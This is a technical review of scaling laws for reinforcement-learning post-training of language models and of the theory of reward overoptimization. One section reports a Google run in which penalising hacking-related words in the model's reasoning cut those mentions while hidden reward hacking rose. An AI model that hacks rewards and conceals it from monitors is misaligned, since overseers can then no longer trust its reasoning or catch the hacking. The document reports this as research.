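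Other researchers have since adopted the sigmoid. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies it to a system that learns to prove theorems partly by practicing on problems it generates itself. The paper measures compute as the number of responses generated, and performance as the share of training problems solved at least once. The fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers removed up to the final 30% of the data or a random half of the points. They still treat the fitted ceiling as an additional measure, not a substitute for long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

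Shorter runs often contain too little information to estimate the performance ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most groups. In the paper's own runs, the sigmoid was often almost indistinguishable from a straight line in log compute over the fitted range.

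## Comparisons across model size, data and pretraining

A single long run shows how performance grows with compute for one model. To learn how the curve depends on the model's size, its pretraining or its training problems, researchers need many runs, and the same budget then pays only for shorter ones. Few of these runs reach a plateau. Researchers have therefore often replaced the sigmoidal law with simpler curves that have no ceiling to estimate. One is the log-linear law, which Meta has also reported for a model of its own:

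R(C) = R_ref + S × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen reference amount of compute, C_ref, and the slope S is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula must fail at high enough compute, because it would predict a pass rate above 100%.

### Learning efficiency and model size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They used GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems from the same collection. They measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, and performance as test loss L, which is 1 minus the pass rate. Their formula is

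log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the level of the curve for each model size, and k(N), which they call learning efficiency, sets how fast the loss falls. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^−k. Efficiency grows with size but approaches a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N₀ is the size at which a model has half the limiting efficiency. Fits to the early part of the base models' runs gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, from which the other values follow:

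| Parameters | k | Reduction in test loss per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 3.2% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 6.4% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 7.6% |
| No limit on size | 0.135 | 8.9% |

Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters doubled efficiency, but going from 32 to 72 billion raised it by only a fifth. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute.

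To test the formula, Tan and colleagues fitted k(N) to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and used it to forecast the efficiency of the largest model. The forecast was 0.103 for the instruction-tuned models, the same as the value from the within-run fits, and 0.122 for the base models, compared with 0.114. The formula therefore forecast the steepness of the curve well, but it does not forecast its height because it has no rule for E(N).

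The limit K_max is much less certain than the efficiency of any of the trained models. The two instruction-tuned fits agree at 72 billion parameters but give limits of 0.144 and 0.128. Determining which is closer would require results from larger models.

The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimization process, not the architecture, governs the scaling, and the shared form supports this. But K_max was 0.089 for Llama and 0.128 for the comparable Qwen models, and the formula doesn't explain the difference. The models' pretraining is an obvious possible cause.

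They also fitted the formula with the number of training problems in place of compute and found nearly the same exponents. This adds little evidence because, for a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of problems processed, and they show algebraically that the exponents must then be equal.

### Repeated problems

Developers often have too few good problems, so Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating them. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and drew them from smaller and smaller subsets, repeating each subset to reach the total. Repeating every problem up to 25 times did not significantly worsen the final loss, but at 100 repetitions the models overfitted. Up to 25 repetitions, the loss depended on the amount of training rather than the variety of problems. This makes it more reasonable to fit one curve across several passes through the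 same problems, as Khatri and colleagues did.

The best number of responses per problem depended on whether the number of problems or the amount of compute was held fixed. In tests of 4 to 32 responses on the 7-billion-parameter models, 32 gave the lowest loss for a given number of problems. For a given amount of compute, fewer responses worked better at low budgets and more worked better at high ones. Choosing the number from short runs would therefore give the wrong setting for a long one, as with batch size in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

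The gains carried over to other mathematics benchmarks but barely to programming or science. Some of the larger models got worse on a set of logic puzzles. The efficiency k therefore describes progress on the kind of problem used in training, and forecasting progress in another subject requires separate evidence.

### Why different curves fit the same runs

If test loss follows a power law, it tends to zero and the pass rate tends to 100%. A power law with the same ceiling overestimated performance in the second half of Khatri and colleagues' longest run. We can't tell from Tan and colleagues' runs whether their power law would eventually do the same, because it predicts that the pass rate approaches 100% so slowly. Their 72-billion-parameter base model reached a pass rate of 60.7%. With k = 0.114, reaching 80% would take about 370 times as much compute.

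In an appendix, they fit a different formula to the same data because their curves looked S-shaped on logarithmic axes. It divides the loss into a fixed part, which depends on model size, and a part that training removes along a sigmoid. When fitted to the first 30% of the training steps, it also closely matched the rest. For the 72-billion-parameter base model, the removable part was 0.31, so by this formula further training could raise the pass rate by at most 31 points. The formula therefore implies that the model will never solve every problem, whereas the earlier formula, which also fits the data, implies that it eventually will.

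A small calculation shows why such disagreements are hard to resolve. If a sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 with exponent B = 1, and x is compute divided by its value at the midpoint, the sigmoid is x/(1 + x). Its tangent at the midpoint, plotted against log compute, is 0.5 + 0.25 ln x.

| Compute, as a multiple of the midpoint | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
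| 2 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.076 |

The sigmoid and the line differ by less than 0.01 between half and twice the midpoint. At ten times the midpoint, the sigmoid gives 0.91 and the line gives 1.08, which is impossible because a pass rate can't exceed 1.

A researcher would fit the line closest to all the points rather than the tangent, and that line is even harder to distinguish from the sigmoid. The best line stays within 0.01 of this sigmoid from 0.27 to 3.7 times the midpoint, a nearly fourteenfold range of compute. Real runs also gain less than 100 points, which makes the gap in points smaller. For a run that gains 30 points in total, the gap over that range is at most 0.3 points, less than the possible sampling error in one of Khatri and colleagues' evaluations. By the end of that range, the model has made 79% of its total gain, but its curve may still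 look straight.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in one formula

The sigmoidal law takes the pretrained model as given, so a developer can't use it to choose a starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice using chess, where models with a few million parameters play well enough to study and researchers can control all of the training data.

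In one study, researchers pretrained models on human chess games from Lichess, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. For reinforcement learning, they used chess puzzles with a single correct line of play and gave a reward of 1 only if every move was right. They trained models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, for a total of 36 runs.

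Their joint law is log-linear in C, the compute spent on reinforcement learning:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

The first term is the pass rate at the reference compute of 10²⁰ FLOPs. It depends only on L_pt, the model's loss on held-out games after pretraining, and rises exponentially as that loss falls. The second term contains the slope, which depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Ten times as many parameters added between 0.4 and 1.4 points, depending on which runs the fit included.

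Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the formula to the other 35 and forecasting the missing curve. The typical error was 1.9 points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss, and 1.0 point when they used its measured value. Forecasting was harder when they left out every model of one size. The errors were 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest, the only case that required forecasting for models larger than those in the fit. They treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for models with more than 680 million parameters.

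The law predicts a model's performance level more accurately than its improvement during a run. In the stricter version of the leave-one-out test, the median R² for individual runs was −0.86. A negative value means that a horizontal line at the run's own average would have fit the data better than the forecast. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs were almost flat, so even a small error makes their R² negative. That is a fair defense of the law's accuracy, but it also means that much of the law's success comes from ranking the pretrained models correctly. When the forecast used the measured pretraining loss, the median R² rose to 0.65.

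A developer can use the law to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Combined with a standard formula for pretraining loss, the law predicts that the best share for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, at the budgets where each size becomes the best choice. In the measured results, the best share also rose with the total budget. These figures apply to success on a single attempt. The fraction of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose during reinforcement learning, but more pretraining often raised it further.

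To check the pattern outside chess, the researchers trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and ran reinforcement learning from 14 checkpoints with between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Lower pretraining loss again correlated with a higher final pass rate, and more tokens with a steeper slope. Because the check used only one model size, loss and token count changed together, so it can't separate their effects.

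### What a slope measures

Shen and colleagues do not present the straight line as an alternative to the sigmoid. They derive it as a local approximation, by taking the sigmoid's slope at one point:

S ≈ B × ln 10 × (R − R0)(A − R) / (A − R0)

The slope therefore depends on how far the run has progressed, so two researchers who observed different parts of the same run would report different slopes. In the earlier example, with a rise from 0 to 1 and B = 1, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is 0.58 at the midpoint but 0.21 when a tenth of the gain is complete.

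In the chess experiments, the best-pretrained models had small slopes on the easiest puzzles because they were already close to their plateau. Shen and colleagues therefore based the law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and described the link between pretraining tokens and slope as a local trend.

They preferred the straight line because their runs contained too little information to estimate the ceiling A, which they call "weakly identified". Many different ceilings fit almost equally well if the other constants change to compensate. Only the runs with 20 million parameters came near enough to a plateau for a usable estimate. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Estimating the ceilings of the larger models would have required about ten times as much compute for each run.

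### A forecast from step 200 to step 350

The two laws can be told apart by extending a run beyond the data used to fit them. Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, which they trained once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They also derive both laws as local approximations in a simplified model of training.

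The mathematics run followed the straight line more closely. The mixed run leveled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its results. The sigmoid was better for the mixed run's average score and for most individual benchmarks. Forecasts were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but brittle on programming and planning.

The two runs may follow the same law. In sigmoid fits of AIME 2024 performance against training steps, the mixed run had made 96% of its total gain by step 200, and the mathematics run had made 82%. A run that was earlier on its sigmoid, with a ceiling somewhat higher than the fitted one, would also have followed the straight line for a while.

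The fitted constants for the mathematics run show how little separates the curves at first:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, AIME 2024 | Straight line, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| 8,400 | 34.9% | 38.4% |

The first row is near the end of the fitted range. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and with 32 responses to each, sampling error can reach 1.5 points per evaluation. This error is larger than the gap in the first row and slightly less than half the gap in the second, so choosing between the laws requires several evaluations late in the run.

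Cheng and colleagues' test was harder in one respect than the one by Khatri and colleagues, because it used separate benchmarks, including some in subjects absent from the mathematics run's training data. Scores on single benchmarks were also less stable than the average of all five, so individual subjects may not follow their forecasts even when the average is smooth.

### Ceilings that depend on the fit

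Some of the ceilings in Cheng and colleagues' fits are clearly not measurements. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model from the mathematics run scored 35.3% at step 200, but the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

The mixed run's fitted ceiling on the same benchmark was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. GPU-hours grew approximately as a power of the number of steps. If that relation had been exact, switching units would have changed B and the midpoint but not the ceiling. Small departures from it moved the ceiling by about 10 points. The researchers warn that their fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits.

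Pretraining laws have a similar problem, even though researchers have fitted them for longer and usually with more data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four published sets of pretraining runs by the standard method, which starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

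Part of this spread arose because the standard search had not found the best fit, but a better search would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-optimal fits instead of a single curve. Their formula has five constants, so the factors don't apply to the sigmoid, but the same recommendation would suit the ceiling A.

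*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 provided analysis code. Most did not report any meaningful test of the law. The paper by Gao and colleagues on overoptimization did report one, but the survey lists its fitting method as unspecified.

Li and colleagues then refitted pretraining laws while varying one choice at a time, including the formula, the learning rate, the range of model sizes and the initial guesses. Every choice affected the result. For example, leaving out their models above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the recommended balance between model size and data. Including checkpoints from the middle of training only sometimes made the fit more stable. In the reinforcement-learning studies, almost every point on a curve is such a checkpoint, so they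 can hardly be left out.

### Straight lines in two games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, researchers trained small networks from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted a straight line to the best Elo score at compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, then tested it at 10 and 100 times the largest budget. Elo scores have no maximum, so the trend need not level off as compute increases.

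At 10 times the compute, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 points too low in Craftax. At 100 times, it was about 80 points too high in both. With an 80-point gap, an agent with the forecast rating would beat the actual agent 61% of the time, so the forecast was still a useful guide. The comparison may slightly overstate the error, because the researchers trained only one model size at the largest budget and another size might have scored higher.

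The agents' average game score was much less predictable than the other measure of their performance, which followed a nearly straight line. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit the score even within the original range, and the forecast for 10 times the compute was far off.

The best model size in Craftax also changed direction as compute increased. A larger network did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. The researchers attribute this to agents first learning to fight enemies, then largely stopping once they had learned to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward. An agent that replaces one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Because this depends on the rules of one game and how its rewards interact, the researchers doubt that a single scaling law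 holds for every reinforcement-learning environment.

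## What developers report from their own large runs

The most informative curves should come from the companies that sell language models, because few other researchers can afford to train at that scale. But these companies mostly publish their curves in launch posts, which leave out much of what a reader would need to test a formula.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, from September 2024, which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1. It reported that o1 improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. Two plots showed accuracy on AIME problems against the logarithm of compute, and in both the points lay close to a straight line. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes.

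A reader can still estimate the slope of such a line, because the gain from each tenfold increase in compute depends only on ratios. The missing numbers matter more for other questions, such as what the run cost or whether another developer got better results with the same budget.

Published budgets are also scarce. DeepSeek reported using 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pretraining. For other models they could cite only ratios, reporting that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

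### Muse Spark

Meta's April 2026 launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark*, reports log-linear growth on the training data in both the single-attempt pass rate and the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. A separate plot shows accuracy rising smoothly on held-out tasks. The text gives no slope, range or number of GPU-hours.

Scores on training problems can rise partly because the model memorizes answers, so Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems. Meta's second plot is evidence that the gains generalize, but Meta claims the log-linear form only for the training data.

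The horizontal axis counts training steps, and a step takes more compute when the model writes more. Meta penalized long reasoning during training. On some evaluations, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again. If response lengths changed this way during training, a line that is straight against the logarithm of steps could bend when plotted against GPU-hours.

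Meta interprets the growth in the 16-attempt measure as a sign that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. A problem with a 2% pass rate has a 28% chance of being solved at least once in 16 independent attempts, and one with a 16% pass rate has a 94% chance. The measure therefore mostly tracks problems the model rarely solves, and its growth is encouraging. Still, sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a loss of diversity. Cheng and colleagues most often found that reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics.

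Meta also calls the gains "predictable" in the post. For pretraining, it says it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the compute needed to reach a given performance. It doesn't describe a similar procedure for reinforcement learning, or any forecast made before the results were in. The curve may be smooth enough to extrapolate, but Meta doesn't report testing this.

### A long climb with changes along the way

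Two months later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gave much more detail. It describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for each token. The company reports log-linear gains over thousands of training steps. It measured them on AIME 2025 and a hard subset of LiveCodeBench during training on science, mathematics and competitive programming. During separate training on coding tasks, it used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Gains on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence of progress than gains on training problems.

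The science and mathematics curve, however, comes from training that was interrupted and restarted. Early on, small numerical mismatches between the software that generated responses and the software that updated the model sometimes accumulated until performance collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, because the instability was already present in the parameters. The team collected about a million successful responses from the run, used them to fine-tune a checkpoint that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and resumed training from there. It used the same procedure to transfer progress to newer base models. It also raised the limit on response length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a late step could require far more compute than an early one.

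The sigmoidal law assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and changes like these can raise its ceiling. Microsoft's curve may therefore be a series of S-shaped stages, each with a higher ceiling than the last and cut short before it leveled off. Such a series can look like a straight line, so the curve is weak evidence against the sigmoid. It is better evidence that engineers can keep a model improving for thousands of steps if they keep changing the setup. The trend can't continue much further on AIME 2025, where the finished model already scores 97.0%.

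Microsoft AI set a target of 0.3 nats for policy entropy and adjusted the upper clipping limit after every step to stay near it. Cui and colleagues' formula predicts that performance will stay constant if entropy does, but performance kept rising. This doesn't clearly refute the formula, because its constants can change with the model and the data, and Microsoft changed the base model while performance was rising.

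### Ord's case that returns are low

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that reinforcement learning makes poor use of additional compute. He compared this training compute with inference compute, the processing a finished model uses to answer a question.

Each of the two o1 plots covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. More inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute, but about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute (or about 4,300 times, at exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase). In a chart from the o3 launch that covers the training of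 both o1 and o3, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate.

The comparison with pretraining is rougher. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites two estimates that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning again needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. This figure is very sensitive to the ratio between the slopes. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases, the figure would be about 30,000.

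Ord's economic argument depends on how large reinforcement learning already is relative to pretraining:

| Reinforcement-learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. The third corresponds to Grok 4, which, judging by an xAI chart, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Up to that point, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because the starting amount was so small. Ord concluded that developers could perhaps afford one more such increase, and that later gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which developers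 pay for every time someone uses the model.

The slope that Ord measured is much flatter than those in controlled runs. With the exponent of 1.7 from Khatri and colleagues' longest run, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes only about five times as much compute. A single sigmoid from 0 to 100% would need an exponent of about 0.3 to match the o3 chart. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's chart, like Microsoft's, joins stages with different recipes and data. The slope would then partly measure how fast OpenAI improved its methods, and would be a weaker guide to what more compute achieves with any one method.

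### Replies to Ord

Readers raised two main objections in the comments on an online copy of the essay *How well does RL scale*. In one, a reader argued that inference compute can't replace reinforcement learning, because every model's performance eventually plateaus as it gets more time to think, and reinforcement learning raises that plateau. The reader asked whether Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning, given 100 times as much inference compute, would match the finished model. If it would not, Ord's exchange rate holds only below the plateau.

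Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets models make good use of longer reasoning, which was about 30 times longer in one comparison of a reasoning model with a base model. But he held that most of the benefit comes from the extra length, so a developer pays once for the training and again for each use. The reader replied that longer reasoning would let models complete longer and more valuable tasks that customers would pay more for. Ord doubted that consumers would. Many of them pay less than $1 a day, and a thousandfold increase in inference compute would bring the price to around $1,000 a day. He thought higher prices more plausible for some industrial uses, such as coding.

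They disagree about how far each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises the plateau. The reader acknowledged this was unclear, and the published charts don't settle it. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, but without published budgets, outsiders can't tell how much of that came from more compute for reinforcement learning and how much from better methods.

The other objection concerned Ord's explanation for the poor scaling. He had written that it is consistent with how little information reinforcement learning provides, less than a ten-thousandth as much per unit of compute as pretraining. Another reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, so the disadvantage would have to grow during training to make the slope flatter. The reader was right, but the objection doesn't affect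 the measurement of the slope.

### Rates of cheating instead of curves

Developers report overoptimization as rates of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. They don't publish curves of gold reward against KL divergence like those of Gao and colleagues.

Microsoft AI's objective contains no KL penalty, and its training repeatedly restarted from newly fine-tuned models, so there is no single starting model from which to measure distance. Before each restart, the team could also filter out responses that showed reward hacking, which would interrupt any trend.

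Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a comparison provides one point per model, and the models differ in pretraining, data and rewards as well as in how far reinforcement learning has moved them.

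*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over its course, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

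If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored hacking by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

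The suspicious words were a proxy for hacking, and they became unreliable once training penalized them. Google could detect this because it also had evidence from the solutions themselves, which served the same purpose as the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the published figures cover only the beginning and end of one run and don't include KL divergence, so we can't tell whether unmentioned hacking grew steadily as the divergence increased or appeared suddenly.

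## Derivations of the reward and distance curve

Since Gao and colleagues published their two formulas for gold reward, other researchers have explained its rise much better than its fall. If rewards under the starting model are roughly Gaussian, the largest possible gain in reward grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Deriving a fall requires a further assumption about the responses with the highest proxy scores, and the shape of the fall depends on that assumption.

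### The square-root bound

Suppose that the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A policy at a KL divergence of K from the starting model can then have an average reward of at most

σ√(2K)

The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + log (average of e^f under the starting model)

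To see why, we can rewrite the second average as an average over the trained policy's responses. Each term becomes e^f × p_start/p_trained, and its logarithm is f − log(p_trained/p_start). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which here is the average of f, minus K. Adding K to both sides gives the inequality.

Now let f be the reward multiplied by a positive number t. For a Gaussian reward, the average of e^f under the starting model is e^(t²σ²/2), so

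t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where its two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K).

The proof uses the Gaussian distribution only to calculate the average of e^f. If that average is smaller than the Gaussian value for every t, as it is for rewards with lighter tails, the same bound holds. Mroueh (2024) proved this more general form in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and pointed out that no training algorithm can exceed the bound. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K, which raises the limit. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to a 2016 analysis by Daniel Russo and James Zou of the bias that arises when analysts choose what to report after looking at their data.

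The bound explains why d is a natural horizontal axis. For Gaussian rewards, it confirms Bai and colleagues' guess that the upper limit on reward is linear in distance.

It also shows that the measured reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), must be wrong near the starting model. With a standard deviation of 1, gold reward can't exceed 1.41d, but the formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it exceeds this limit at small distances. With the invented constants used earlier (α = 1, β = 0.4), this happens below about 0.13 nats. The same conflict arises for any gold reward with Gaussian or lighter tails.

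### How close real methods come

The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, on which DPO also relies, reaches the bound exactly. It multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(t × reward) and then normalizes, where t = 1/λ and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is Gaussian with variance σ², this shifts the whole reward distribution up by tσ² without changing its width, and the KL divergence from the original policy is t²σ²/2 nats.

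Best-of-n comes close. The table assumes a Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1 and uses the common formula K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | K, nats | Bound | Average reward of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

That formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, so it can only overstate K, and the resulting limit on the gain is looser but still holds. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. Mroueh gives another proof of the upper bound that, under certain conditions, allows different responses to have the same reward.

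For rewards that aren't Gaussian, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact result. Under the ideal policy, log(p_trained/p_start) equals reward/λ minus a constant. Averaging both sides under each policy and subtracting gives

gain = λ × [KL(trained, start) + KL(start, trained)]

The second divergence swaps the roles of the two policies. For a Gaussian reward, the exact result agrees with the square-root scaling, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present it as disproving that scaling. Both divergences then equal K, λ is σ/√(2K), and the product is again σ√(2K). The exact result differs from the bound only when the rewards are not Gaussian.

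Researchers can calculate the limit before any training, from the starting model's responses and their rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety task, using 10,000 responses per prompt. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every KL divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO were far below it, even in the best run from an extensive search over training settings.

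This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. It also means that the bound can't determine the constants for reinforcement learning, because a policy well inside the bound can follow many different curves.

### Why Gaussian errors never cause a fall

The bound applies to whichever reward one measures, so a policy trained on a proxy needs a second calculation for the gold reward. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, and the gold reward has standard deviation σ. Among responses whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average, the average gold reward is ρσz. If the policy chooses responses only by their proxy score, as best-of-n and the ideal policy do, then at the limit

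gold gain = ρσ√(2K)

With a correlation ρ of 0.6 and a budget of 6 nats, the gold reward rises by 2.1 standard deviations instead of 3.5. As long as ρ is positive, the curve against d is a rising straight line with a lower slope, so more optimization always adds gold reward.

The noise model that Gao and colleagues used to interpret α is a special case, in which the proxy's error is independent of the gold reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence. At high proxy scores, the gold reward is then the proxy score multiplied by

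(V_gold + cov) / (V_gold + V_error + 2 cov)

where cov is the covariance between the gold reward and the error. If V_gold is 1 and V_error is 0.5, this factor is 0.67 with no covariance, 0.61 with a covariance of 0.4 and 0.86 with −0.4. A negative covariance helps because a response with a high proxy score must then have overcome an error that tends to pull the score down. As long as the error varies less than the gold reward, the factor is positive and the gold reward keeps rising.

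Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the average gold reward of responses above a high proxy threshold keeps growing, even though the correlation between proxy and gold reward among those responses shrinks towards zero. A developer who checked only that correlation would wrongly conclude that optimization had stopped helping.

The gap between the ideal and the actual gold reward can grow even while the actual reward rises. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this gap for training on a proxy and show that the proxy's errors matter more as the KL penalty weakens. They offer this as an explanation of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. But in the Gaussian case the gap is (1 − ρ)σ√(2K), which grows with K while the gold reward also grows, so something else must make the measured curves turn downward.

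### A toy case with a peak

A small change to the Gaussian case is enough. The following example is an illustration, not a model of any real system. Let the proxy score x have a standard Gaussian distribution under the starting model, and let the expected gold reward of a response with score x be

αx − β(x² − 1)

The first term rewards a higher proxy score. The second makes the gold reward bend down at extreme scores, and the −1 keeps the starting average at zero. At a KL divergence of K, the ideal policy moves the average of x from 0 to s = √(2K) and leaves its variance at 1. The average of x² is then s² + 1, so

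gold reward = αs − βs²

Since s = 1.41d, this has the form of the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with √2 α and 2β as its constants.

Setting α = 0.71 and β = 0.1 reproduces the earlier invented example, in which reward peaks at 1.25 at about 6.25 nats. A straight line in x then accounts for 96% of the variation in expected gold reward across the starting model's responses. Expected gold reward falls only above x = 3.5, a score that the starting model exceeds about once in 5,000 responses. A test on ordinary responses would barely detect this curvature, which may be why accuracy on held-out comparisons has been a poor guide to overoptimization.

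The same method can derive almost any smooth curve, so this derivation is only weak support for the best-of-n formula. Replacing x² − 1 with x³ − 3x turns βs² into βs³, and other polynomials give other powers of s. The example produces the best-of-n form because it uses a quadratic, the simplest way to bend a straight line. Measured curves may follow that form for the same reason, since a quadratic term is usually the first correction to a straight line. If so, the formula is an approximation that should fail at larger distances. No choice of polynomial reproduces the reinforcement-learning formula near zero, because that formula's slope is infinite there.

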